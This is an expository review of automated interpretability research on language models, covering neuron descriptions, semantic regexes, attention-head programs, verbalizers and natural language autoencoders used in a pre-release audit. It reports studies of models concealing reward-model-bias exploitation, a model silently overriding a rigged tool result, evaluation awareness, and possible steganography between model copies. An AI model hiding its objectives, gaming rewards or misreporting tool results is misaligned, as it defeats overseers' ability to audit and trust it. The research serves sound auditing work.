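Huang and colleagues ran such tests on groups of neurons with descriptions about numbers, verbs, times or places, starting with the highest-scoring descriptions. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital. On most tasks, changing neurons chosen by their descriptions had about the same effect as changing neurons chosen at random. Only the descriptions about numbers picked out neurons with a larger effect. The effect was much larger when they chose neurons by how closely their activations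 followed the relevant words, so the network did contain neurons that affected the tasks, but GPT-4's descriptions didn't identify them.

Changing a single neuron did not change the answer in any of the tasks. This is as much evidence against using single neurons as units of explanation as it is against the descriptions, because the network seems to spread each concept over hundreds of neurons.

Huang and colleagues also doubt that ordinary language is precise enough. More than 30 percent of the GPT-2 descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Another description is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and a reader can't tell whether it includes question marks. Huang and colleagues suggest using a formal language instead, such as a programming language.

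### Revising a description after it fails

A less drastic remedy is to have the explainer model check its own descriptions for mistakes. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an LLM agent writes 12 texts that should activate a feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, runs them through the target model, and revises the description up to four times. All the versions are then ranked using seven measures, including detection and fuzzing.

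One revision changed a feature's description from expressions of knowledge in texts on technology to informal French. Overall, a revised description ranked first for 64 percent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando present these figures as a consistent improvement, but they compare each original with up to four revised versions. If all five were equally good, one of the revised versions would come first 80 percent of the time by chance. To show that revision helps, they would have to compare the original with only the final version, on texts the agent hadn't used.

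### Describing what a feature does to the output

Testing more inputs can't help explain a feature whose inputs have nothing in common. In a Pythia model, EleutherAI found a feature that was active on unrelated function words and punctuation, and that made the tokens "she", "her" and "herself" more likely. Nobody could have guessed from the texts that activated it that its role was to promote feminine pronouns.

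Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the explainer model this kind of information. A feature corresponds to a direction v in the model's activations. At its last step, the target model multiplies its activations by a matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. One of their methods, VocabProj, applies this step to the feature alone:

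token scores = W × LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling before that step. The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest, and describes what the feature promotes or suppresses. The other method, TokenChange, sets the feature to a high value while the model processes 32 random prompts, and records which tokens' scores change most. Both methods take much less computation than searching a large collection for texts that activate the feature.

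They tested whether each description matched the inputs that activate the feature and the feature's effect on the model's output. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones, and the description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the target model continued prompts such as "I think" with the feature turned up, and did the same for each of two random features. A judge LLM then had to pick which of the three sets of continuations matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

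Descriptions based on activating texts usually did better on the input test, while those based on outputs usually did better on the output test. For SAE features from the activations that pass between Gemma-2's layers, the judge chose correctly for 49.2 percent of the descriptions based on activating texts, 56.5 percent of those from VocabProj and 54.9 percent of those from TokenChange. Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence generally improved results on both tests.

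A manual comparison of descriptions for 100 features suggests why. For 41 percent of the features, the descriptions from activating texts and from VocabProj were similar. For 23 percent, they covered different but compatible aspects. One feature, for example, was active in texts about business competition and promoted words about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". For another 23 percent, the VocabProj description was more general, and for 13 percent the two had no clear connection.

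The output descriptions also helped with "dead" features, for which nobody had found an activating text. Prompts based on these descriptions activated 62 percent of the dead features from the activations between layers, but only 9 percent of those from inside the layers. Most of these successes came from prompts of two tokens, one of which marked the start of the text. They show that these features can be active, but not that ordinary text ever activates them.

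This answers part of Huang and colleagues' objection, since the output test measures an effect on the model. But that effect comes from turning a feature up, often far beyond its normal range, and may differ from the feature's effect when the model reads ordinary text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe the output test as fairly noisy. An input test that counts any positive difference as a pass is easy to pass, so a pass gives little information about how precise a description is.

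### Semantic regexes

Boggust and colleagues take up the suggestion of a formal language. A regular expression, or regex, is a compact pattern that programmers use to search for text. Their semantic regexes add meaning to such patterns. A *symbol* matches an exact string, a *lexeme* matches all forms of a word, and a *field* matches any member of a category. Other elements put these in sequence, offer alternatives, or restrict a match to a context such as politics. For example,

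`[:field political title:][:field last name:]`

describes a feature that is active on a politician's last name after a title, as in "President Lincoln".

Boggust and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe 100 SAE features per layer of GPT-2 and Gemma-2, once as semantic regexes and once in free text with each of two established methods. GPT-4o-mini also scored the descriptions. The researchers report that the regexes were as accurate as free text. Their statistical tests, which allowed a margin of 5 percent, confirm this for all three sets of features when accuracy is measured by whether texts written from the description activate the feature. For detection, the tests confirm it only on GPT-2.

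The regexes had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for the two free-text methods. They were also more consistent. When GPT-4o-mini described the same feature repeatedly from different samples of activating texts, it produced identical regexes 33.6 percent of the time, while the free-text methods gave identical descriptions 12.2 and 0.0 percent of the time.

Some of this difference comes from the languages themselves, because a language with few expressions has fewer ways to write the same thing, while two differently worded sentences can mean the same thing. Identical regexes can also be wrong in the same way. But consistency is useful because two features with the same regex are easy to recognise as possible duplicates.

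The language still leaves some ambiguity, such as whether `[:symbol fruit:]` also matches "Fruit". The regex `[:field musician:]` described a feature that responds to famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but a reader might expect the feature to respond to "guitarist". Boggust and colleagues ran a study in which AI experts used the descriptions, and the results were mostly favourable to the regexes.

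Ordinary code can check for a symbol, but a person or model has to decide what belongs to a field, and these tests used an LLM for that. A semantic regex is therefore more precise than a sentence but, unlike a program, can't run by itself.

### Python programs for attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, describe attention heads with ordinary Python. An attention head moves information between the tokens of a text. For each token, it computes a row of weights that determine how much information comes from each of the tokens it can attend to. The weights in a row are never negative and sum to one. In models such as GPT-2, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The rows form a matrix

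A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

where Q and K are tables of numbers that the head computes from the previous layer, d is the length of their rows, and softmax turns each row of results into weights. The program has to produce A from the text alone, without access to the network's activations.

Hayes and colleagues recorded these matrices, or attention maps, while the target model processed texts from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. They summarised the strongest 2.5 percent of the weights as pairs of tokens, such as a verb and the pronoun it attends to, in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote a Python function, which could use libraries that identify parts of speech. The model was given the function's best and worst results and revised it once. Hayes and colleagues kept whichever version did better on held-out texts.

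The score compares the true matrix A with the function's matrix B:

overlap = (sum of the smaller of A and B in each position) / (sum of the larger of A and B in each position)

Suppose the true weights in one row are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the function assigns 1 to the first token and 0 to the other two. Taking the smaller of the two weights for each token gives 0.7, 0 and 0, which sum to 0.7. Taking the larger gives 1, 0.2 and 0.1, which sum to 1.3. The overlap is 0.7 / 1.3, or about 0.54, although 70 percent of the weight is in the right place. By the same arithmetic, an overlap of 79 percent means about 88 percent of the weight is in the right place.

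After writing a program for every head, Hayes and colleagues tried all the programs in a model's collection on each head and kept the program with the highest overlap for that head.

| Target model | Heads | Mean overlap, program written for the head | Mean overlap, best program (appendix) | Mean overlap, best program (main text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 46% | 61% | 69% |
| TinyLlama | 704 | 28% | 67% | 74% |
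| Llama-3B | 672 | not measured | not measured | 79% |

They also wrote programs for the 144 heads of BERT, which fit much less well. In BERT a token can attend to later tokens too, so the patterns are more complicated. All the programs together cost about $150.

### Figures that disagree

The last two columns of the table should match because the paper describes them as the same quantity, but it reports different means for them. The abstract gives a third figure, a median overlap of up to 70 percent. This could be consistent with a mean of 79 percent for Llama-3B only if a large share of its heads scored close to 100 percent. The appendix instead describes that model's scores as generally moderate and GPT-2's as better matches, although the main text states that overlap increases with model size. The abstract also gives the number of programs as fewer than 1,000, while the main text gives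 it as 1,664, one for each head in the four models.

Short programs can still reproduce much of the attention in these models, but the claim about size is unreliable. The lower figures are the more cautious choice for GPT-2 and TinyLlama.

### Programs written for other heads

The best program for 95.8 percent of GPT-2's heads and 99.9 percent of TinyLlama's was one Claude had written for a different head. Hayes and colleagues take this as a sign that some programs can describe many heads. This is plausible, since many heads do similar things, such as attending mainly to the first token.

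It also shows that Claude learned little from the attention maps of a particular head. By chance, the program written for a head would score highest in the collection for about one head per model. It did so for six of GPT-2's 144 heads and one of TinyLlama's 704. Near-duplicates in the collection could make these counts misleadingly low, because the original program may lose by only a small margin. But switching to the best program raised TinyLlama's mean overlap by 39 points, so many of the original programs must have been far off. Most of the success on that model came from searching a large collection of candidates.

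### Putting the programs into the network

Overlap measures resemblance, so Hayes and colleagues also tested the programs inside the target model. While the model processed a text, they replaced the matrix a head would have computed with the program's matrix and left the rest of the network to run as usual. They started with the heads that had the highest overlap and gradually replaced more heads.

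They measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual next tokens a higher probability. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. With 25 percent of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16 percent on average, enough to raise a perplexity of 10 to 11.6. It is unclear from the abstract whether this is the result for the best model or an average over three. The texts came from TinyStories, as did the examples that Claude had seen.

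Replacing up to 30 or 40 percent of the heads caused no significant loss of accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. Each test used 200 questions, so the standard error of each accuracy score is up to 3.5 percentage points, and a small loss could easily go unnoticed.

For comparison, Hayes and colleagues gave heads programs from the wrong category, such as a grammatical program for a head that attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000 percent within the first 5 to 10 percent of heads changed, so the choice of program matters. But a wrong program also passes misplaced information to later layers, which can do more harm than removing the head.

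Deleting the heads is the fairer comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deleting heads raised perplexity more than replacing the same share with programs did, at every share tested. In TinyLlama, the effects on perplexity were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads were deleted or replaced. On the multiple-choice tests, deletion and replacement had almost the same effect until they covered about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's.

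Hayes and colleagues suspect that the first heads they replaced were largely attention sinks, which put most of their weight on one token, often the first, and contribute little. A very simple program matches such a head almost perfectly, so the overlap score is highest for many of the heads that least need explaining. If a model still performs well after these heads are replaced, that is weak evidence for the programs. The heads replaced later provide better evidence, because replacing them with programs did less damage than deleting them.

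The paper's claim that the programs almost completely capture the role of 30 to 40 percent of heads is too strong for this reason, and also because each program supplies only the attention weights, which determine where information comes from. The network still computes what information the head passes on, and the program doesn't describe that.

### What substitution can show

Substitution measures how much an explanation's errors change the model's output, whereas correlation and overlap measure only the size of the errors. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the first token and 0.1 on the borrower's name. A program that puts everything on the first token has an overlap of 0.82, but if the model needs that 0.1 to repeat the name later, replacing the head with the program will damage the output. A program that puts 0.6 on the first token, 0.1 on the name and 0.3 on a comma has an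 overlap of only 0.54, but it may do less harm if the first token and the comma carry no useful information.

In Hayes and colleagues' experiments, programs with higher overlap generally caused a smaller rise in perplexity when substituted for heads. Overlap is therefore a reasonable way to choose candidates when trying substitution on every head would take too much compute.

Substitution is also possible for a description in words, but only if an LLM turns the description into activations first. Bills and colleagues defined such a score, which Atkinson and Feucht explain. They replace a neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measure how much the target model's output probabilities change. Then they do the same with the neuron's average activation on every token:

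score = 1 − (change with predicted activations / change with average activation)

The score is 1 if the predictions leave the output unchanged and 0 if they are no better than a constant, the average activation. If the predicted activations change the output by 0.015 and the average changes it by 0.020, the score is 0.25. Comparing with a constant serves the same purpose as comparing with deletion, because a neuron that does nothing can't score highly just because replacing it is harmless. Bills and colleagues found that this test took too much computation to use widely, and relied mostly on correlation.

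A good description can score low on this test because the LLM simulator misreads it. A program can be run directly in place of the part it explains, without an LLM to interpret it. If this substitution fails, the program is wrong about something that affects the output, and a reader can inspect the code to find the error.

A successful substitution shows only that a program works on the texts in the test. A program that doesn't handle a rare construction will pass if those texts don't contain it. A stronger test of Hayes and colleagues' method would replace only the heads whose deletion clearly damages the model, use texts from sources other than TinyStories, and report results separately for programs that Claude wrote for the head being replaced.

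## Experiments in which a model is described by a copy or relative of itself

Hayes and colleagues had Claude write programs for GPT-2 and Llama models, which other companies developed. In other experiments, the explainer model is a copy or a relative of the target model. A copy starts with the same weights. Models in the same family, such as Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, have different weights but the same developer. Models from different developers can also resemble each other because they learned from similar data, as most LLMs probably did.

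A copy might give better descriptions because it has the same concepts as the target, encoded in the same directions. But using a copy makes some mistakes harder to notice. Suppose the bank's evaluator reads "my late husband" in a loan file and wrongly answers that the file mentions a late payment. A copy asked to explain the answer may misread the phrase too, and so may a model of the same family that reviews the explanation.

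The copy may also write a plausible description without using the activations, because it can often guess from the topic of a text what a model like itself would compute. If two copies learn to exchange texts, they may develop steganography.

### Whether models have privileged access to themselves

A model has privileged access if it can use information about its own internal state that an outside observer can't. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) tested for this by fine-tuning several models to explain several target models. The explainers had to describe the target's features and predict the effects of replacing some of its activations and of removing parts of its input. On all three tasks, a model explained itself better than other models did, even more capable ones. The more similar an explainer was to its target, the better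 it described the target's features.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports no such advantage on a different task, predicting how a model will behave when its prompt changes. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned from examples of its own behavior and of the other's. A model trained on the other's behavior predicted that behavior as well as the other model did.

The two results may be compatible. A copy can read a feature's direction with layers that already use it, while a different model has to learn to read it from scratch. The training examples give both models the same information about outward behavior, so a copy has less of an advantage in describing that behavior.

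### Questions that the input text already answers

An explainer that receives activations directly is called a verbalizer. Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined two verbalization methods in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*. Patchscopes inserts the activation of a single token into the verbalizer without training it. LIT fine-tunes the verbalizer to answer questions about the activations of all tokens. In a typical test, the target model reads a text about the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the activations.

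As a baseline, they gave the same LLM the text and the question but no activations. With Llama as both target and verbalizer, LIT answered 64 percent of the questions correctly, Patchscopes 38 percent and the baseline 64 percent. With Ministral, another open model, the figures were 61, 27 and 68 percent. A high score on these questions therefore does not show that a verbalizer gets any information from the activations beyond what is in the text.

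They also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and then had Llama answer from the reconstruction alone. Llama named the right currency 82 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for LIT, and an athlete's sport 76 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for LIT. The activations therefore contain enough of the text that a verbalizer could recover it and answer from general knowledge, which is called text inversion. These results don't prove that verbalizers work this way.

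In a further experiment, Millicent Li and colleagues found that verbalizers often answered with facts that they had learned but the target had not. For example, a verbalizer might name the country a person called Alice comes from after reading the activations of a target that never learned it. The answer must then come from the verbalizer's own training rather than from the target's activations.

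This kind of guessing is hardest to detect when the verbalizer is a copy of the model it describes. If both models have learned the same facts, the verbalizer gives the same answer whether it reads the activation or relies on its own training. An unrelated verbalizer would avoid this ambiguity, but it worked poorly in these experiments. When Ministral verbalized Llama's activations with LIT, it answered at most 20 percent of the questions in any category, whereas Llama answered between 41 and 84 percent.

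*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty with activation oracles, which are verbalizers trained to answer questions. The oracles hallucinate, and text inversion makes them hard to evaluate. The paper's changes to the training made the oracles only marginally more capable.

### Two copies and a text between them

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) describes a method that needs no questions or labelled answers. The method trains two copies of the target model together as a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The first copy, the verbalizer, receives one activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, is trained to compute the original activation from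 this text alone.

Training minimises the reconstruction error

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation of one token at one layer, z is the text that the verbalizer writes about h, and R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The double bars with the square stand for the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two vectors. All activations are first scaled to length one.

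The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression from texts to activations. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, because a text can't change gradually. It receives a higher reward for a text that gives a smaller reconstruction error, and so becomes more likely to write such texts.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

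Here h̄ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss does not require the text to be readable or true. A fresh copy of the model also writes nonsense at first, because it has never received a late-layer activation in place of a word. In early runs without preparation, some NLAs produced garbled text even as their FVE rose.

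The researchers therefore began with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed the four or five features that a language model would use to predict the next word. The verbalizer learned to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. During the reinforcement learning that followed, a penalty kept the verbalizer from straying too far from this style.

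The summaries make the text readable, but the verbalizer first learns from Claude's guesses about what a language model is thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt for the summaries "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

### Looking for hidden content

If the wording carries a hidden code, changing the wording should damage the reconstruction even when the meaning stays the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training. Compressing a description to two or three sentences, which removes information, lowered the FVE much more.

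Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found something similar for an NLA with a Qwen model as its target. When another LLM reworded the descriptions without changing their meaning, the damage was only 2.1 percent of that caused by using the description of a different activation.

These tests make a code based on word choice or order unlikely. They can't detect a code based on subject matter, because translation preserves the subject matter. If a verbalizer always mentioned a royal dynasty to signal something unrelated, the French translation would mention the dynasty too.

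The verbalizer could also reduce the error by copying the text that the target has read, and it does sometimes quote whole sentences. It can't always copy the whole text, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and the researchers also trained on activations from longer texts.

### False claims in the descriptions

NLA descriptions contain many confabulations, specific claims that are false but stated as fact. To study them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim against the text. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or details such as quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text's subject. For example, for a text on Korean historical records, the NLA named the chronicle "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which the text doesn't mention.

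Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found a similar result with oracles that had to name a secret word. When the oracle answered in free text, agreement among twenty sampled answers gave the best-calibrated estimate of its confidence. But neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so their descriptions can repeat a plausible mistake as easily as a fact.

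Deleting true claims from a description raised the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, and deleting a false but related claim raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. A false claim can therefore help the reconstructor if it is about roughly the right subject, so training puts little pressure on the model to remove it. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Experiments have also produced deliberately misleading descriptions.

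*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reduced the false claims by adding a second reward. For a short period at the end of training, an LLM judge rewarded claims that the text confirmed and penalised those it contradicted. This substantially improved accuracy, but using the judge throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. The judge also cannot check claims about the target's reasoning, the kind an auditor most wants to rely on, because it has nothing to compare them with.

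### Identifying an activation and describing it truthfully

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object to the training criterion. They argue that reconstruction can show that a text identifies an activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does. In their example, a description states that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the activation. If the second were false but pointed to the same region, the score would be just as good.

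Denamganaï tested a version of this objection. He gave the reconstructor pairs of descriptions and checked which one produced a vector closer to the real activation. When the alternatives described other conversations, the NLA's own description produced the closer vector in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed in one claim, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark", the NLA's description did so only 60.2 percent of the time. With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is not clearly better than guessing.

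The experiment is small, and it counts the NLA's original description as true. Many claims in such descriptions are false, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would move the result towards 50 percent. The altered descriptions also shared at least 96 percent of their wording with the originals, so any reconstructor would have trouble telling them apart. But those small differences are the ones that matter to an auditor checking whether a particular claim is right.

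### Changing the model by editing the text

Editing a description provides a test that doesn't depend on the reconstruction score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has to "grab it". At the end of this line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit several times, before the model had written the second line.

The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into vectors, then added a scaled version of the difference to the model's activation at the line break. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense.

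The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added vector may have made that word more likely without changing any plan. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, where the NLA read a layer that earlier research had linked to planning.

A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, without adding "odd" or any particular number, and steered the model with the difference between the vectors for the two versions. It gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector.

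Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures a belief that influences the choice. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influences the choice but point out that it could equally represent the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

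### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian. In five of these conversations, the NLA's descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model switched to it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. This is the best-supported of the audit's findings, because the training data are evidence independent of the NLA.

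In another case, the user asked for a calculation whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the model's calculator to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the NLA, the model had worked out the answer in advance and used it instead of the tool's result. The researchers confirmed this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model processed the question.

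The audit also looked for evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that somebody is testing it. For each transcript, the researchers ran the NLA on 50 random tokens of the model's response, and an LLM grader flagged the transcript if any of the descriptions referred to a test. The grader flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4 percent), and both were conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its response.

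A transcript counts if any one of its 50 descriptions qualifies, so even rare grading errors can affect the results. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, it would wrongly flag about 5 percent of transcripts. The low rate on coding sessions suggests that such errors were rare, but 50 sessions are too few to be sure.

No record exists of what the model represented, so the researchers tried to change what it represented. Steering Opus 4.6 towards evaluation awareness raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering it away lowered the rate. When Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on each, though several differences were within the noise.

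These changes show that the measure responds to some difference between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld argue that an activation representing "this prompt looks artificial" would respond in the same way, even if the model drew no conclusion about being tested. The measure also missed some awareness in one evaluation, where the model could blackmail an engineer and Opus 4.6's output mentioned the test more often than the NLA's did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend the measure only for comparing evaluations, not for estimating how strongly the model suspects a test.

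The public announcement, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), was less careful. Its subtitle is "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who reads such claims will treat a description as testimony, or the absence of a suspicious one as proof of innocence.

### Finding a hidden objective

For a more demanding test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a hidden objective. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the models that score an LLM's answers during training. According to the study, all reward models share 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

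An LLM agent had to find out why the model behaved oddly. An agent with an NLA and the ability to talk to the model could succeed without seeing any training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and found descriptions that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models. SAEs didn't reliably help, because they had features for individual biases but none for the general idea of such biases.

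The NLA was less useful in other conditions. An agent that could search only the documents from the first stage of training usually found the Oxford study almost at once, and adding the NLA gave it no advantage. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviors that agents found. Descriptions from NLAs that read a later layer included specific biases but not reward models, so an auditor can't conclude that an idea is absent just because it's missing from an NLA's descriptions.

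It is also unclear how much of the descriptions' content came from the activations. The researchers trained the NLA on generic texts, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its weights already encoded the Oxford study. The verbalizer may have read the idea of reward-model bias from the activation, or recognised the chocolate and added the idea itself. Either would help an auditor learn what the model had been taught, but only the first would show what the model was computing when it wrote the recipe.

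### Verbalizers that don't share the secret

Researchers can separate these explanations by using a verbalizer that lacks the target's secret. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes such a test with models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. The verbalizer came from the original model and had no exposure to the fine-tuned ones. When three of the fine-tuned models were given exactly the same text, the NLA gave a different answer for each. Neither text inversion nor the verbalizer's own memory can explain the differences, because the text and the verbalizer were the same each time.

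*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that an NLA can work on lightly fine-tuned versions of its target. The NLA describes the result of subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. These descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models. On the harder task of detecting emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in general, NLAs did better than a method that uses only outputs but worse than the best existing methods.

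Bazzani and Mossing developed tests closer to real audits. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blog author's age group, the period of a book, and a writer's native language. Qwen received either the text or NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations from reading the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text for almost all of the 32 wordings of each question. This isn't an independent replication, because Mossing also worked on the original NLA paper.

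The descriptions therefore contain information that Qwen couldn't report from the text. But some of it may come from inferences the verbalizer learned to make itself, rather than from the activations. A useful control would be another copy of Qwen trained to write similar descriptions directly from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was also much more accurate than Qwen when given only the text, so a stronger model reading the text can sometimes replace an NLA.

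In another test, an LLM judge tried to tell from the NLA description alone why Qwen had given a wrong answer. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. If it chose the marked option, it might have followed the hint or not known the answer. The researchers determined which by asking again without the hint. None of their improvements to the NLA clearly helped the judge. The researchers suggest that the activations may contain little information about what Qwen would have done without the hint.

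A better reconstruction also does not guarantee a more useful description. All the main measures improved in the first 100 of 500 rounds of training. After that, the reconstruction error kept falling, but the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for a maths problem or to help identify a book's period.

### Claude models in every role

Claude models took part in almost every stage of the original NLA study, as targets, verbalizers, authors and judges.

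| Task | Model | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the starting summaries | Claude Opus 4.5 | The researchers did not study the biases carefully |
| Judging claims against the text | Claude Haiku 4.5 | The researchers call it generally reliable, with some errors |
| Flagging evaluation awareness | LLM grader | Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with it on 97 percent |
| Making test prompts more realistic | Claude | Spot checks by hand, and a separate Claude grader |
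| Investigating the hidden objective | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The researchers knew the right answer |
| Grading the investigations | Claude Opus 4.6 | Two researchers graded 22 reports by hand |

The researchers revised the last grader's instructions until it agreed with them on the 22 reports, so that agreement doesn't show how well it graded the others. They also added a rule to give credit for evidence from inside the model. The rule is reasonable, but it helps agents with NLAs more than agents that can only search documents.

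A shared error is least likely to matter where the judge can compare a claim with a text or a known answer. It matters more where Claude has to decide whether a description refers to a test, though the hand grading there is reassuring. The starting summaries are the weakest point, since no one can check what Haiku or Opus was "thinking" when it read a snippet.

### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

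An LLM reviewer adds less the more often it makes the same mistakes as the model it reviews. Suppose an explainer gets 20 of 100 descriptions wrong. A reviewer with a 20 percent chance of approving each wrong description, regardless of why it is wrong, will let through about four. If the reviewer shares the misunderstanding behind 12 of the 20, it will let through at least those 12.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 349 models on one set of benchmarks, the rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for pairs from the same company and 7.6 points higher for pairs with the same architecture. The rate for two closely related Llama models was 97 percent. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they had different developers.

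A reviewer from another company therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer.

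Both studies used questions with fixed answers, so the exact rates may not apply to descriptions of activations. But a model that judges whether a description sounds right could easily show the same tendency to favor a plausible wrong answer. Agreement among several Claude models is weak evidence for a description, and a test on the target model, such as steering, gives stronger evidence.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

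Related models can also influence each other through training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who told one model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes acquired the obsession, although nothing in its training data mentioned cats. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning, and found it in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a small Qwen model.

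The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. If that is right, the effect may be much weaker when training changes all of a model's weights.

Subliminal learning happens during training, so it could affect an explainer that learns from another model's descriptions, but not a reviewer that only reads them. The verbalizers for the Claude models learned from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, and a person who read every summary might not notice a trait that passed through them. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions wouldn't reveal the trait either, because it would affect what the verbalizer writes about as well as the wording. A more direct check would be to train the same NLA twice, once from Claude's summaries and once from an unrelated LLM's, and compare what the two verbalizers write about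 the same activations.

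## Studies with readers and reports from practical use

Only experiments with people can show whether a short list of features with visible weights leads to better judgements than an opaque score. In a large set of such experiments that predates features written by LLMs, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had 3,800 members of the public estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression.

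### Seeing the weights and missing the mistake

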